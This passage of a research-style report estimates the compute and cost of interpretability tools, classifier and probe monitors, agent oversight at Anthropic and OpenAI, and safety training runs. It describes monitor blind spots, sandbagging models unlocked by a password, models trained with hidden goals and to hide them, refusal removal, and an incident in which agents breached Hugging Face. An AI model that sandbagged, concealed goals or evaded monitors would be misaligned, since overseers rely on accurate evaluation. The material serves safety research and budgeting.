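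The researchers didn't know the best settings in advance, so for each layer and dictionary size they trained several autoencoders with different penalties on active features. They had stored the activations and could retrain whenever they liked. The main release had more than 400 autoencoders, and the extra runs brought the total to over 2,000. A budget for one final run per layer can therefore be too low by a factor of about five, which would raise the $92,000 in the worked example to $460,000.

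Reading the data back fast enough is also hard. Training an autoencoder takes so little computation per token that a single training job on the 9-billion-parameter model had to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk to keep its chips busy. Lieberum and colleagues set up shared servers so that several training jobs could use each read. When data arrived on time, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for a 131,000-feature autoencoder in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours.

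### Sparse computation and dead features

Dense training uses most of its arithmetic on inactive features. For each token, it does six large matrix multiplications of about 2dm FLOP each, with one in the encoder, one in the decoder and four to compute the gradients. OpenAI's code, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), does only the encoder multiplication in full. Once the encoder has picked the active features, the other five multiplications can skip the inactive ones. In theory, this reduces training compute by up to a factor of six.

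In the example, it would reduce the compute needed for the 80 dictionaries from 1.3% of pretraining compute to about 0.2%, and for the larger ones from 21% to 3.5%. In a small project, it would also make running the model take more compute than training the dictionary. A dictionary for the middle layer alone would need about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP of training, while running the 70-billion-parameter model up to that layer would take about 7 × 10^20. The two steps together would cost under $1,000.

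Training also wastes compute on features that stop activating. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, 2% of the features in the 1-million-feature dictionary were "dead", meaning that they didn't activate once in 10 million tokens. The share was 35% at 4 million features and 65% at 34 million, so the largest dictionary had only about 12 million working features. To reduce the number of dead features, Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second training objective that uses dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7% of the features died in their 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. The extra objective added about 10% to the compute.

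Larger dictionaries also need more text. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as m^0.65, where m is the number of features. Sixteen times as many features would need about six times as many tokens and almost a hundred times as much total compute. If 10 billion tokens is enough for the million-feature dictionaries in the example, training the larger ones to the same point would take about 127% of the compute used for pretraining without sparse code, or 21% with it. Very large dictionaries may need even more tokens than this trend predicts, because otherwise there would eventually be almost no text to train each feature on. Gao and colleagues also found that bigger models needed bigger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

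In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself. In the worked example, dense training on only 10 billion tokens would take as much compute as pretraining at about 80 million features per layer. Nobody knows how many features a model has, so this example can't be used to estimate the compute needed to find them all.

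A team can avoid much of the training compute by covering fewer layers. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research training programme, places autoencoders only at intervals through the model. In the 80-layer example, training one at every eighth layer would take an eighth of the compute needed to cover every layer. This makes it harder to see what happens in the skipped layers, but for many questions it is a reasonable trade-off.

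A university can run small experiments. The language-model autoencoder in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took about 24 hours to train on one A100, the chip that preceded the H100. At larger scale, most of the difficulty is in splitting the work across hundreds of chips. After its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic (2024) wrote that further progress needed more engineers.

### Labelling millions of features

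A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions, called features, and someone has to work out what each one represents. No person could go through millions of them, so researchers use a language model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The labelling model reads passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, then writes an explanation of the feature. A model then uses that explanation to guess which passages in a shuffled set activate the feature. The explanation's score is the share the model gets right.

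If each of these two steps takes 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, labelling and scoring one feature costs 2.5 cents at the earlier list prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens. Doing this for a million-feature dictionary costs about $26,000, and doing it for all 80 layers costs $2.1 million, over twenty times as much as training the dictionaries. A developer that uses its own chips pays far less, but measured in FLOPs, labelling still takes more than half as much compute as dense training and over three times as much as sparse training. A smaller labelling model would be cheaper but somewhat less accurate.

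More careful scoring takes more compute. If a feature activates on "don't stop" and "can't stop", the label "stop" will score well in any test that uses only passages where the feature is active. To catch the mistake, the scorer also needs passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. Gao and colleagues called this kind of check "extremely expensive" when GPT-4 has to predict a feature's activity on each token. They used a program that needs less compute and looks for the shortest strings of text that activate a feature, although it captures only very simple patterns.

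A label written from a feature's strongest activations can also make its meaning seem clearer than it is. Gao and colleagues reported that many of the features they found, especially in GPT-4, didn't yet have a single clear meaning when they looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones.

Few investigations need a label for every feature. Researchers can start from the behaviour they want to explain, use one backward pass to estimate how much each active feature contributed to it, and label only the features that contributed most. At 2.5 cents each, 1,000 labels cost $25. Labelling the whole dictionary is worthwhile mainly if people will search it repeatedly, or if an auditor wants to look for dangerous concepts without a particular behaviour in mind.

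### Testing whether the features matter

A feature can match a concept and still have no effect on the model's output. To check, researchers change the feature's value during a run and watch what the model produces. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for unsafe code at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. Without the change, it wrote the same program correctly. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model can have a feature for deception because its training text discusses deception, and they didn't claim that any of the features they found were already useful for making models safe.

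Each test requires only a short generation, but there are many features, and each may need several prompts because it may matter only in some contexts. Testing each of the example's 84 million features on ten 200-token prompts would take more than a quarter of the compute used for dense training.

It takes less compute to test a whole dictionary at once by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting text. The score depends heavily on what the model's performance is compared with. OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder scores 98.2% on a scale where 0% is the score for wiping the layer's activations. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The second measure is more informative for safety work, because what the reconstruction leaves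 out could include the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) raised another problem with reconstruction scores. A few activations in a language model are far larger than the rest and can dominate the average error. The paper retested public autoencoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on up to 100,000 activations each, which takes almost no compute. The developers of the Qwen set had filtered out very large activations during training without specifying the threshold, so the retest had to include several. Developers could therefore use a lot of compute to improve a score that partly reflects how they treated a few tokens.

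### What the large projects used

Developers have published only partial information about the resources their biggest projects required. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI paper, lists the training settings for an autoencoder on GPT-4o. Google DeepMind (2025) gave storage and parameter totals in its December announcement of Gemma Scope 2.

| Source | Model and layers | Size of the work | What it disclosed about cost |
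|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | 1, 4 and 34 million features | Model size withheld |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, one layer | 16 million features, 40 billion tokens | Work split 512 ways; too little compute to finish training fully |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, all layers of two models and three layers of a third | Over 2,000 autoencoders, 4 to 16 billion tokens each | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; 20 pebibytes stored |
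| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o, one layer | 2.1 million features, 136 billion tokens | Training settings only |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, all layers of five models | Over 1 trillion parameters | About 110 petabytes stored |

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A fifth of that is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly $70,000 at the rate used above. This is close to the dense total in the worked example, even though Gemma 2's largest model has only 27 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders at three locations in each layer with several penalty settings, while the example has one autoencoder per layer.

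OpenAI hasn't published the width of GPT-4, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much compute its autoencoder took to train. If the width were 10,000, dense training would have taken about 8 × 10^22 FLOP for a single layer, and the sparse code could have reduced this to a little over 10^22. The GPT-4o autoencoder had an eighth as many features but more than three times as many training tokens, so at equal width it would have needed a little under half as much compute. OpenAI trained it on the base model and then applied it to later, post-trained versions, which spread the training compute over many experiments.

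McDougall and colleagues saved compute in a similar way. For chat versions of Gemma 3, they fine-tuned the autoencoders they had trained on the base models, using conversations as data. This reduces the compute needed to repeat interpretability work, but only across versions of the same base model.

### Tracing computation across layers

A dictionary for one layer shows which concepts are present at that point, but not how the model gets from one to the next. To trace those steps, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads activations at one layer and helps predict the output of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and all later ones. (A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) The researchers can then build what they call an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others on the way to the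 output for a particular prompt.

Because a feature writes to half the layers on average, the decoder is very large. With M features in total, width d and L layers, there are about dM encoder weights and dML/2 decoder weights, and dense training on N tokens takes about 6dMN(1 + L/2) FLOP. The paper's appendix estimates the cost for two Gemma 2 models:

- For the 2-billion-parameter model, 2 million features and 1 billion tokens take 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 210 H100-hours.
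- For the 9-billion-parameter model, 5 million features and 3 billion tokens take 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 3,844 H100-hours.

The formula gives 3.9 × 10^20 and 7.1 × 10^21 FLOP for these models. At $2 an hour, the runs would cost about $420 and $7,700. The second model is about four times as large as the first, but its run would cost about 18 times as much.

Anthropic trained its biggest transcoder, which had 30 million features, on about 16 billion tokens of activations from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is not public. With the same settings, training a transcoder for the 70-billion-parameter example would take almost 10^24 FLOP, which is 15% of the model's pretraining compute and would cost about $1.1 million. Ameisen and colleagues didn't use code that exploits sparsity, which could in principle reduce the FLOP by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 40 in this example.

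Google DeepMind used a version of OpenAI's sparse code for its multi-layer tools. McDougall and colleagues explain that this code makes the arithmetic grow roughly linearly with the number of layers, rather than with its square. The number of parameters still grows with the square, so they had to spread the decoder over many chips. They also started the multi-layer tools from dictionaries already trained on single layers. Even so, they trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they trained a related tool on four selected layers.

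Drawing a graph for a short prompt takes little compute compared with training. Most of that compute goes to backward passes through the original model, one for each active feature. Doubling the prompt's length doubles both the number of active features and the amount of text each pass covers, so a full graph takes about four times the compute. The 500-call agent's transcript of 505,000 tokens is about 5,000 times as long as a 100-token prompt, so a complete graph of it would take about 25 million times the compute. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes compute only the most influential parts of a graph, starting from the output and working backwards. For a long agentic run, an investigator would have to choose a few suspicious steps to trace.

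The graphs are also incomplete. When the largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model replaced the feed-forward blocks, it reproduced the model's next token on about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back what the transcoder misses as an unexplained error. The method doesn't explain why the model's attention moves information from one token to another. Because a transcoder is pushed to use few features, it can also skip an intermediate step that the model takes.

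Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that substitutes requiring less compute, even the model's own neurons, can produce useful insights. Other researchers have since replicated one of Anthropic's case studies using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, and got similar results without training a dictionary. If this also works on larger models, circuit tracing could need much less compute up front.

### Newer methods that skip the dictionary

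In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper uses the Jacobian lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how much each activation affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts. Researchers can calculate this effect directly from the model, without training a second network to reconstruct its activations.

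In the 70-billion-parameter example, one backward pass measures how all earlier activations affect one of the 8,192 numbers in the final layer. Doing this for every number and averaging over 1,000 passages of 100 tokens each would take roughly 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or $250, for all layers together. Researchers could use many more passages and still spend less than on a set of dictionaries.

The lens covers only part of what a model computes. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the patterns the lens finds, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its more complex abilities. These patterns play little part in fluent speech, correct grammar or simple recall. An auditor could use the lens to look for deliberate planning, but might miss a harmful habit that works more like a reflex.

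Other methods train a copy of the model to describe activations in words. Researchers insert activations into the copy's input, ask a question about them, and reward accurate answers. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter copy on 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and cost less than $50. Writing a 100-token description takes about 800 times as much compute as running one activation through the encoder of a million-feature autoencoder, but describing every token of the 505,000-token transcript at one layer would still take only about four H100-hours. Checking the answers is the main expense, because a model can write a fluent description of something that isn't in the activations.

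### Whether large dictionaries repay their cost

The case against large dictionaries is that simpler methods often do the same job better. To detect a known property, such as harmful intent in a request, researchers can train a probe on labelled examples. Running the 70-billion-parameter model over 10,000 examples of 200 tokens takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or nine minutes on one H100, and training the probe adds almost nothing. The 80 dense dictionaries take about 300,000 times as much compute as the probe. The probe also uses little enough compute to run on live traffic.

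In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes on raw activations had detected harmful intent better than probes on sparse autoencoder features in its tests, and it gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Ameisen and colleagues, who work on related tools at Anthropic, also list poor performance on classification and steering among the known weaknesses of autoencoders. The finding is more credible because the two laboratories are competitors and both have invested heavily in the method.

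Google DeepMind kept working on the tools, though, and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, with about five times as much stored data as the first version. McDougall and colleagues write that over the year they had become less excited about new autoencoder designs and more interested in tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour in real models. They also wanted other researchers to test autoencoders against simple baselines on practical tasks, so they evidently considered it an open question which works better.

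Researchers can only build a probe if they know what to look for and have examples of it, but the most important problem in a pre-release audit may be one that nobody has thought of. OpenAI used its GPT-4o autoencoder to study why models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can start misbehaving in unrelated ways. Researchers could search for what had changed inside the model without first guessing what it was. Anthropic has used features in a similar way to assess new Claude models before release, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. Because the goal is known, researchers can use such a model to test whether an auditing method finds it.

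These examples show that researchers can use dictionaries to find possible explanations and then confirm them by experiment. The examples don't show that a method that uses less compute would have missed anything the dictionaries revealed, or that a larger dictionary would have revealed more. A feature's absence is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the dictionary may have missed the concept or split it among many features.

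A company of Anthropic's size can easily afford interpretability compute. Even $10 million of it would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Cost matters more to outside researchers, and Lieberum and colleagues gave the high cost of training as their reason for releasing Gemma Scope publicly. For an auditor with a limited budget, a single middle-layer dictionary, at under $1,000 in the worked example, is easy to justify next to long agentic tests at $71 a run. A full set for all 80 layers is harder to justify, because the $92,000 it costs would pay for about 1,300 of those runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 0.23% in one scenario. No published audit has compared these two uses of the money.

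## The recurring cost of checking systems in use

The cost of checking every output or action grows with the model's use, unlike the cost of an interpretability dictionary or a set of release tests. The 3,000-run test described earlier costs about $213,000. Suppose customers give the released model 1,000 tasks of the same length every day, and a second model at the same price reads each transcript for about $2.50. After twelve weeks, the checks will have cost about as much as the test. At 100,000 tasks a day, they would cost more than the test on the first day and about $90 million over a year.

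### Three kinds of checker

The overhead of a check is its cost as a share of the work it checks:

overhead = (tokens read × checker's cost per token) / cost of the work being checked

If the checker also writes tokens, such as reasoning before a verdict, their cost goes on top.

By the simple rule, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to handle an exchange of 1,000 tokens, counting both the question and the answer. A classifier with 4 billion parameters that reads the same tokens needs 8 × 10^12 FLOP, an overhead of about 15%. The table compares this overhead with that of a probe and of a second copy of the model. The per-token figures for the probe and the classifier come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper.

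| Checker | FLOP per token | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on every layer | 377,000 | 0.0007% |
| Classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 15% |
| Full model with 27 billion parameters | 54 billion | 100% |

A probe takes so little compute because the model has already computed the activations to write its answer. The probe only multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Probes can still be fairly accurate. In 2025 Anthropic reported that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they checked. Newer probes by Cunningham and colleagues almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although they flagged more harmless science questions.

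A company can also retrain a copy of the model's last layer as a detector, which takes more compute than a probe but less than a full classifier. Anthropic found that such detectors did better than separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. In a model with 80 layers, the extra layer would add a little over 1% to the compute, while the separate classifier would add 25%.

Probes have one-time costs too. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so each new model generally needs a new probe, while a classifier that reads text can move from one model to the next. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that training on long texts cost over ten times as much as training on short ones, for similar results. The Google DeepMind team instead changed how the probe combines its scores. Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short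 harmful passage, so one of their designs uses only the highest-scoring tokens. The change let the team train on short texts and still get better results on long ones.

A classifier that reads text needs its own forward pass. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, estimated the overhead from 1,000 random exchanges on Claude.ai. One classifier read the user's message and wrote a single token as its verdict. Another read Claude's answer and produced a score directly, without writing any tokens. The paper also estimated the overhead of classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which required running them and counting the tokens they wrote.

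A full model is the most expensive of the three on a short exchange. Kramár and colleagues point out that using one model to monitor every interaction of an equally capable model could double the cost.

### Reviewing an agent after the run or before each action

The overhead of using a full model to review a long agentic task depends mostly on when it reads the transcript. If a reviewer as large as the agent reads the transcript only once, after the run ends, it adds less than 4% to the $71 cost of the 500-call run.

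But a review after the run can't stop a harmful action. If the reviewer has to read the whole record before approving each of the 500 actions, it rereads the record as often as the agent does. With the same caching discount, that costs about $66, or 93% of the agent's bill. If the reviewer also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the cost rises to about 110% of the agent's bill.

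A reviewer could save money by reading only the latest 5,000 tokens before each action. This costs $12.50, or 18%, at the uncached price, and under 2% with a model at a tenth of the price. But the reviewer would miss anything that looks suspicious only when compared with an action from hours earlier. To catch these cases too, a company can run a quick, narrow check before each action and a fuller one afterwards.

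In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its coding agents with a full model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, at maximum reasoning effort, according to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026).

### Why a cheap first check lowers the average

Most traffic is harmless, so a company can run a cheap check on everything and an expensive one on the few cases that look suspicious. The average cost per case is then:

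average cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

The first check can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. On average, the system therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the paper reports. To save much more, the team had to reduce the compute used by the first check, so it replaced the first classifier with a probe.

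A probe adds almost no compute, so the total depends almost entirely on the share of traffic it passes to the second classifier. In a trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5%. By the formula, this takes about 18 times less compute than running the second classifier on everything. A similar system had used 100 times less compute than the classifier alone on a fixed test set, so reductions measured in the laboratory may not fully carry over to real traffic.

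Kramár and colleagues' system accepts prompts that the probe scores low, flags those it scores high, and sends only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini, it made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was large. The paper also reports a combination that beat Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would require sending Gemini only about 2% of prompts if those were of average length. The tests covered users' prompts, not the model's answers, and checked only for requests for help with cyberattacks.

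### How Anthropic's overhead fell

Anthropic's first classifiers increased compute costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic, which puts the newer system at roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions with each other. The last column of the table multiplies their relative costs by 23.7% to estimate what each version adds to the cost of running the model:

| System | Cost relative to the first system | Estimated addition to the model's compute |
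|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 24% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 36% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 7% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The estimates are rough because the 2026 paper rebuilt the first system with its own choice of models, but the last estimate agrees with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. The table also shows that the 50% increase in compute that Anthropic's announcement mentions for the second version is relative to the first classifiers, not the model itself.

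The second version used more compute because a larger classifier read Claude's answers. The third used 5.4 times less than the second. Basing the main classifier on a newer model and running more efficient software reduced compute by a factor of three, and the two-stage design reduced it by a further factor of 1.8.

Refusals didn't rise as compute use fell. The original system refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, while the latest refused 0.05% of queries in the December trial.

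The 1% figure also depends on which model the system protects, because the same classifier adds a larger share of compute to a smaller model. The trial ran on Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic gives the overhead for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. If a model took a fifth as much compute per token as Opus 4.0, the same second-stage classifier would add about 5%.

### Anthropic's agents

These classifiers look for a narrow range of harmful content in conversations, but agent monitors have to look for many kinds of misbehaviour in long records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform in August 2026. The online monitor usually checked each action within seconds, before the agent carried it out.

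The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month, or nearly 400 a second. It blocked a little over 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. Each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. Even short delays add up over a long task. If each check took two seconds, the 500-call agent would spend almost 17 minutes waiting for approval.

A second, offline monitor reviews activity afterwards, looking for problems that develop gradually or involve several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the monitor flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts.

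These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If the online monitor covered the same transcripts, its billion decisions a month would average only two to five per transcript. That is very few for agents doing research and engineering, so the two monitors probably cover different sets of work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company extended offline monitoring in August to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

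The first check has to be cheap because it covers far more transcripts than the later ones. If all 50 million transcripts were as long as the 500-call agent's, having a model read them once would cost $125 million a week at list price, more than a third of Anthropic's average weekly spending on compute in the first half of 2026. Reading only the 100,000 flagged transcripts, at the same length, would cost about $250,000 a week. The real transcripts are probably much shorter, which would lower both figures. If a person spent an hour on each of the final 50 cases, at the $120 an hour used earlier, that would cost $6,000 a week.

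According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic's published measures of oversight are how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes and how often it flags behaviour. None of these measures compute. To apply the overhead formula, an outsider would also need to know the size of the monitors and how much text they read for each decision. In the 500-call example, changing only those two factors raised the overhead of checking every action from under 2% to 93%.

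### OpenAI's monitoring of tool use

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal coding agents and left out many research workloads. OpenAI now aims to cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company has also published an overhead figure for its agents.

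OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute at each stage. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning.

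OpenAI estimates that all this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. For the 500-call agent, 20% would be about $14, enough for a model at the same price to read the finished transcript more than five times. Safety tests that use tools are monitored too, so at that rate the 3,000-run test would cost about $256,000 instead of $213,000.

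The gap between 20% and Anthropic's 1% doesn't mean that OpenAI's system is less efficient. Reading the activations should take very little compute, so most of the 20% probably goes to the investigators. If an investigation took as much compute as the work it examined, OpenAI could reach 20% by investigating a fifth of the work. If it took four times as much, investigating 5% of the work would be enough. OpenAI hasn't published the share it investigates or how much compute an investigation takes, so outsiders can't tell whether better first-stage classifiers would save much compute.

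The 20% is also measured against monitored inference only, so if half of a company's inference were monitored, its total inference compute would rise by 10%. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its inference it monitors, but the amount has grown since August. When it released Astra on 3 September, it began monitoring all customer use of the model with tools for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute this takes as "significant" but gives no number. The customer system is similar to the internal one, but the 20% estimate may not apply to it, because customers' work could trigger more or fewer investigations than training and tests do.

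OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the company made this assessment itself, after it knew what to look for. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and built a classifier to monitor them before resuming most of the work. An overhead of 20% may be a smaller burden than stopping a training run for weeks.

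## Training runs done for safety

Researchers can answer some safety questions only by training a model further or training a new one. They may want to know whether a model is hiding an ability, whether an audit would catch a hidden flaw, or which part of the training data caused a behaviour. A token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, but a run's total compute depends far more on the number of tokens. Published experiments range from fine-tuning on a single example to pretraining models from scratch.

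### Fine-tuning to reveal an ability

A larger inference budget won't draw out an ability if the model refuses the task or sandbags, meaning it underperforms on purpose. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. A red team fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had only harmless quirks. In 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, a blue team classified one of the five correctly. With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, it got two right.

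Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Fine-tuning on one correct answer to a question from the test restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but fine-tuning on examples from other tests didn't work. Training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This training takes almost no compute. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one pass over a 1,000-token example takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, or less than a second on one H100 at the rate used for the interpretability estimates. The evaluator then has to rerun the test, which takes far more compute. She also needs a correct answer to train on. The blue team got its answers from a stronger model, but a person might have to write them for a frontier model.

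Without such answers, evaluators can use reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, because anyone who downloads a model can train it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the 120-billion-parameter version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget for chips, which would pay for at least 500,000 H100-hours at $2 an hour. This figure is not what OpenAI spent. The trained model still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

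Evaluators can work out the training method on a small model, but they have to apply it to the large model that the company plans to release, because they want to know what that particular model can do.

### Versions without safety training

Helpful-only versions are useful because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues made a helpful-only version through further reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general science score held up.

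A company can save compute by keeping a checkpoint from before safety training, but that checkpoint may also lack later training that made the model more capable. Removing refusals from the finished model gives a closer match to its capabilities. Storing the weights takes little space, since 100 billion parameters at two bytes each fill 200 gigabytes. As with any fine-tuned copy, the main cost is the chips that run it.

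### Models with planted flaws

When an audit finds nothing, either the model has no serious flaw or the auditors missed one. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss flaws by training known flaws into models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

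They trained small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, and left the original weights fixed. This takes about four operations per weight per token instead of six, because the fixed weights need no gradients of their own. They planted a behaviour using either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents describing a fictional model that behaved that way. If each document had 1,000 tokens, training on all 40,000 would take about six H100-hours and cost $12. Writing them would cost about $1,000 per behaviour at $25 per million tokens.

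The audits probably took much more compute than the training. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The agent wrote about 25,000 tokens per investigation, or roughly 290 million in total, and also read the tools' output.

With ordinary chat, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many opening texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Ready-made sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. This is some evidence against spending an audit budget on them, though the result covers only one set of autoencoders and one investigating agent.

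The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but it gained much less on those trained on conversations. A flaw that develops by itself might be harder or easier to find than either. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms to pursue a goal. A larger test model wouldn't fix this, since its flaw would still be artificial.

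### Retraining with data removed

Researchers can test whether certain data causes a behaviour by training two models that differ only in that data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models misbehave partly because they are trained on so much text about misbehaving AI. They compared versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The version trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action in 45% of test questions, while a version trained without most text about AI chose it in 31%. Adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered the rate to 9%.

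Each full run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. Tice and colleagues saved money on the unfiltered version by reusing a checkpoint from EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of models trained with and without dangerous knowledge. They also found that changing only the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit of the added stories, so a team that already has a base model could test such a change for about $4,000.

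The error bars in these results cover only different wordings of the questions, so they don't show how much the rates would vary if the researchers trained the same model again. Measuring that would take several more runs at $40,000 each. Later training can also change the result. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI did worse than the unfiltered one at first, but better after both had gone through the same post-training, so testing only the base models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the finished ones.

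Filtering training data also takes compute. A 4-billion-parameter classifier would need 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP to process 550 billion tokens, almost a fifth of the compute needed to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model on them. Anthropic found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive for scanning a whole pretraining dataset and used a smaller, slightly less accurate classifier. EleutherAI used keyword rules and a small model.

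Retraining a frontier model even once is a major expense. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter example from the interpretability section takes about 280 times as much compute as one of Tice and colleagues' runs and costs about $7 million. In Fortune (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI points out that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive. She thinks the large companies could afford it, but they keep the details of their pretraining secret.

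Tests on small models can show that a type of data has an effect, but may misjudge how large the effect is. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing medical text worked better as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on the filtered data would have needed 7,000 times as much compute to predict medical text as well as one trained on unfiltered data. A company that tested the filter only on a much smaller model would have underestimated its effect.

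### Testing checkpoints from one run

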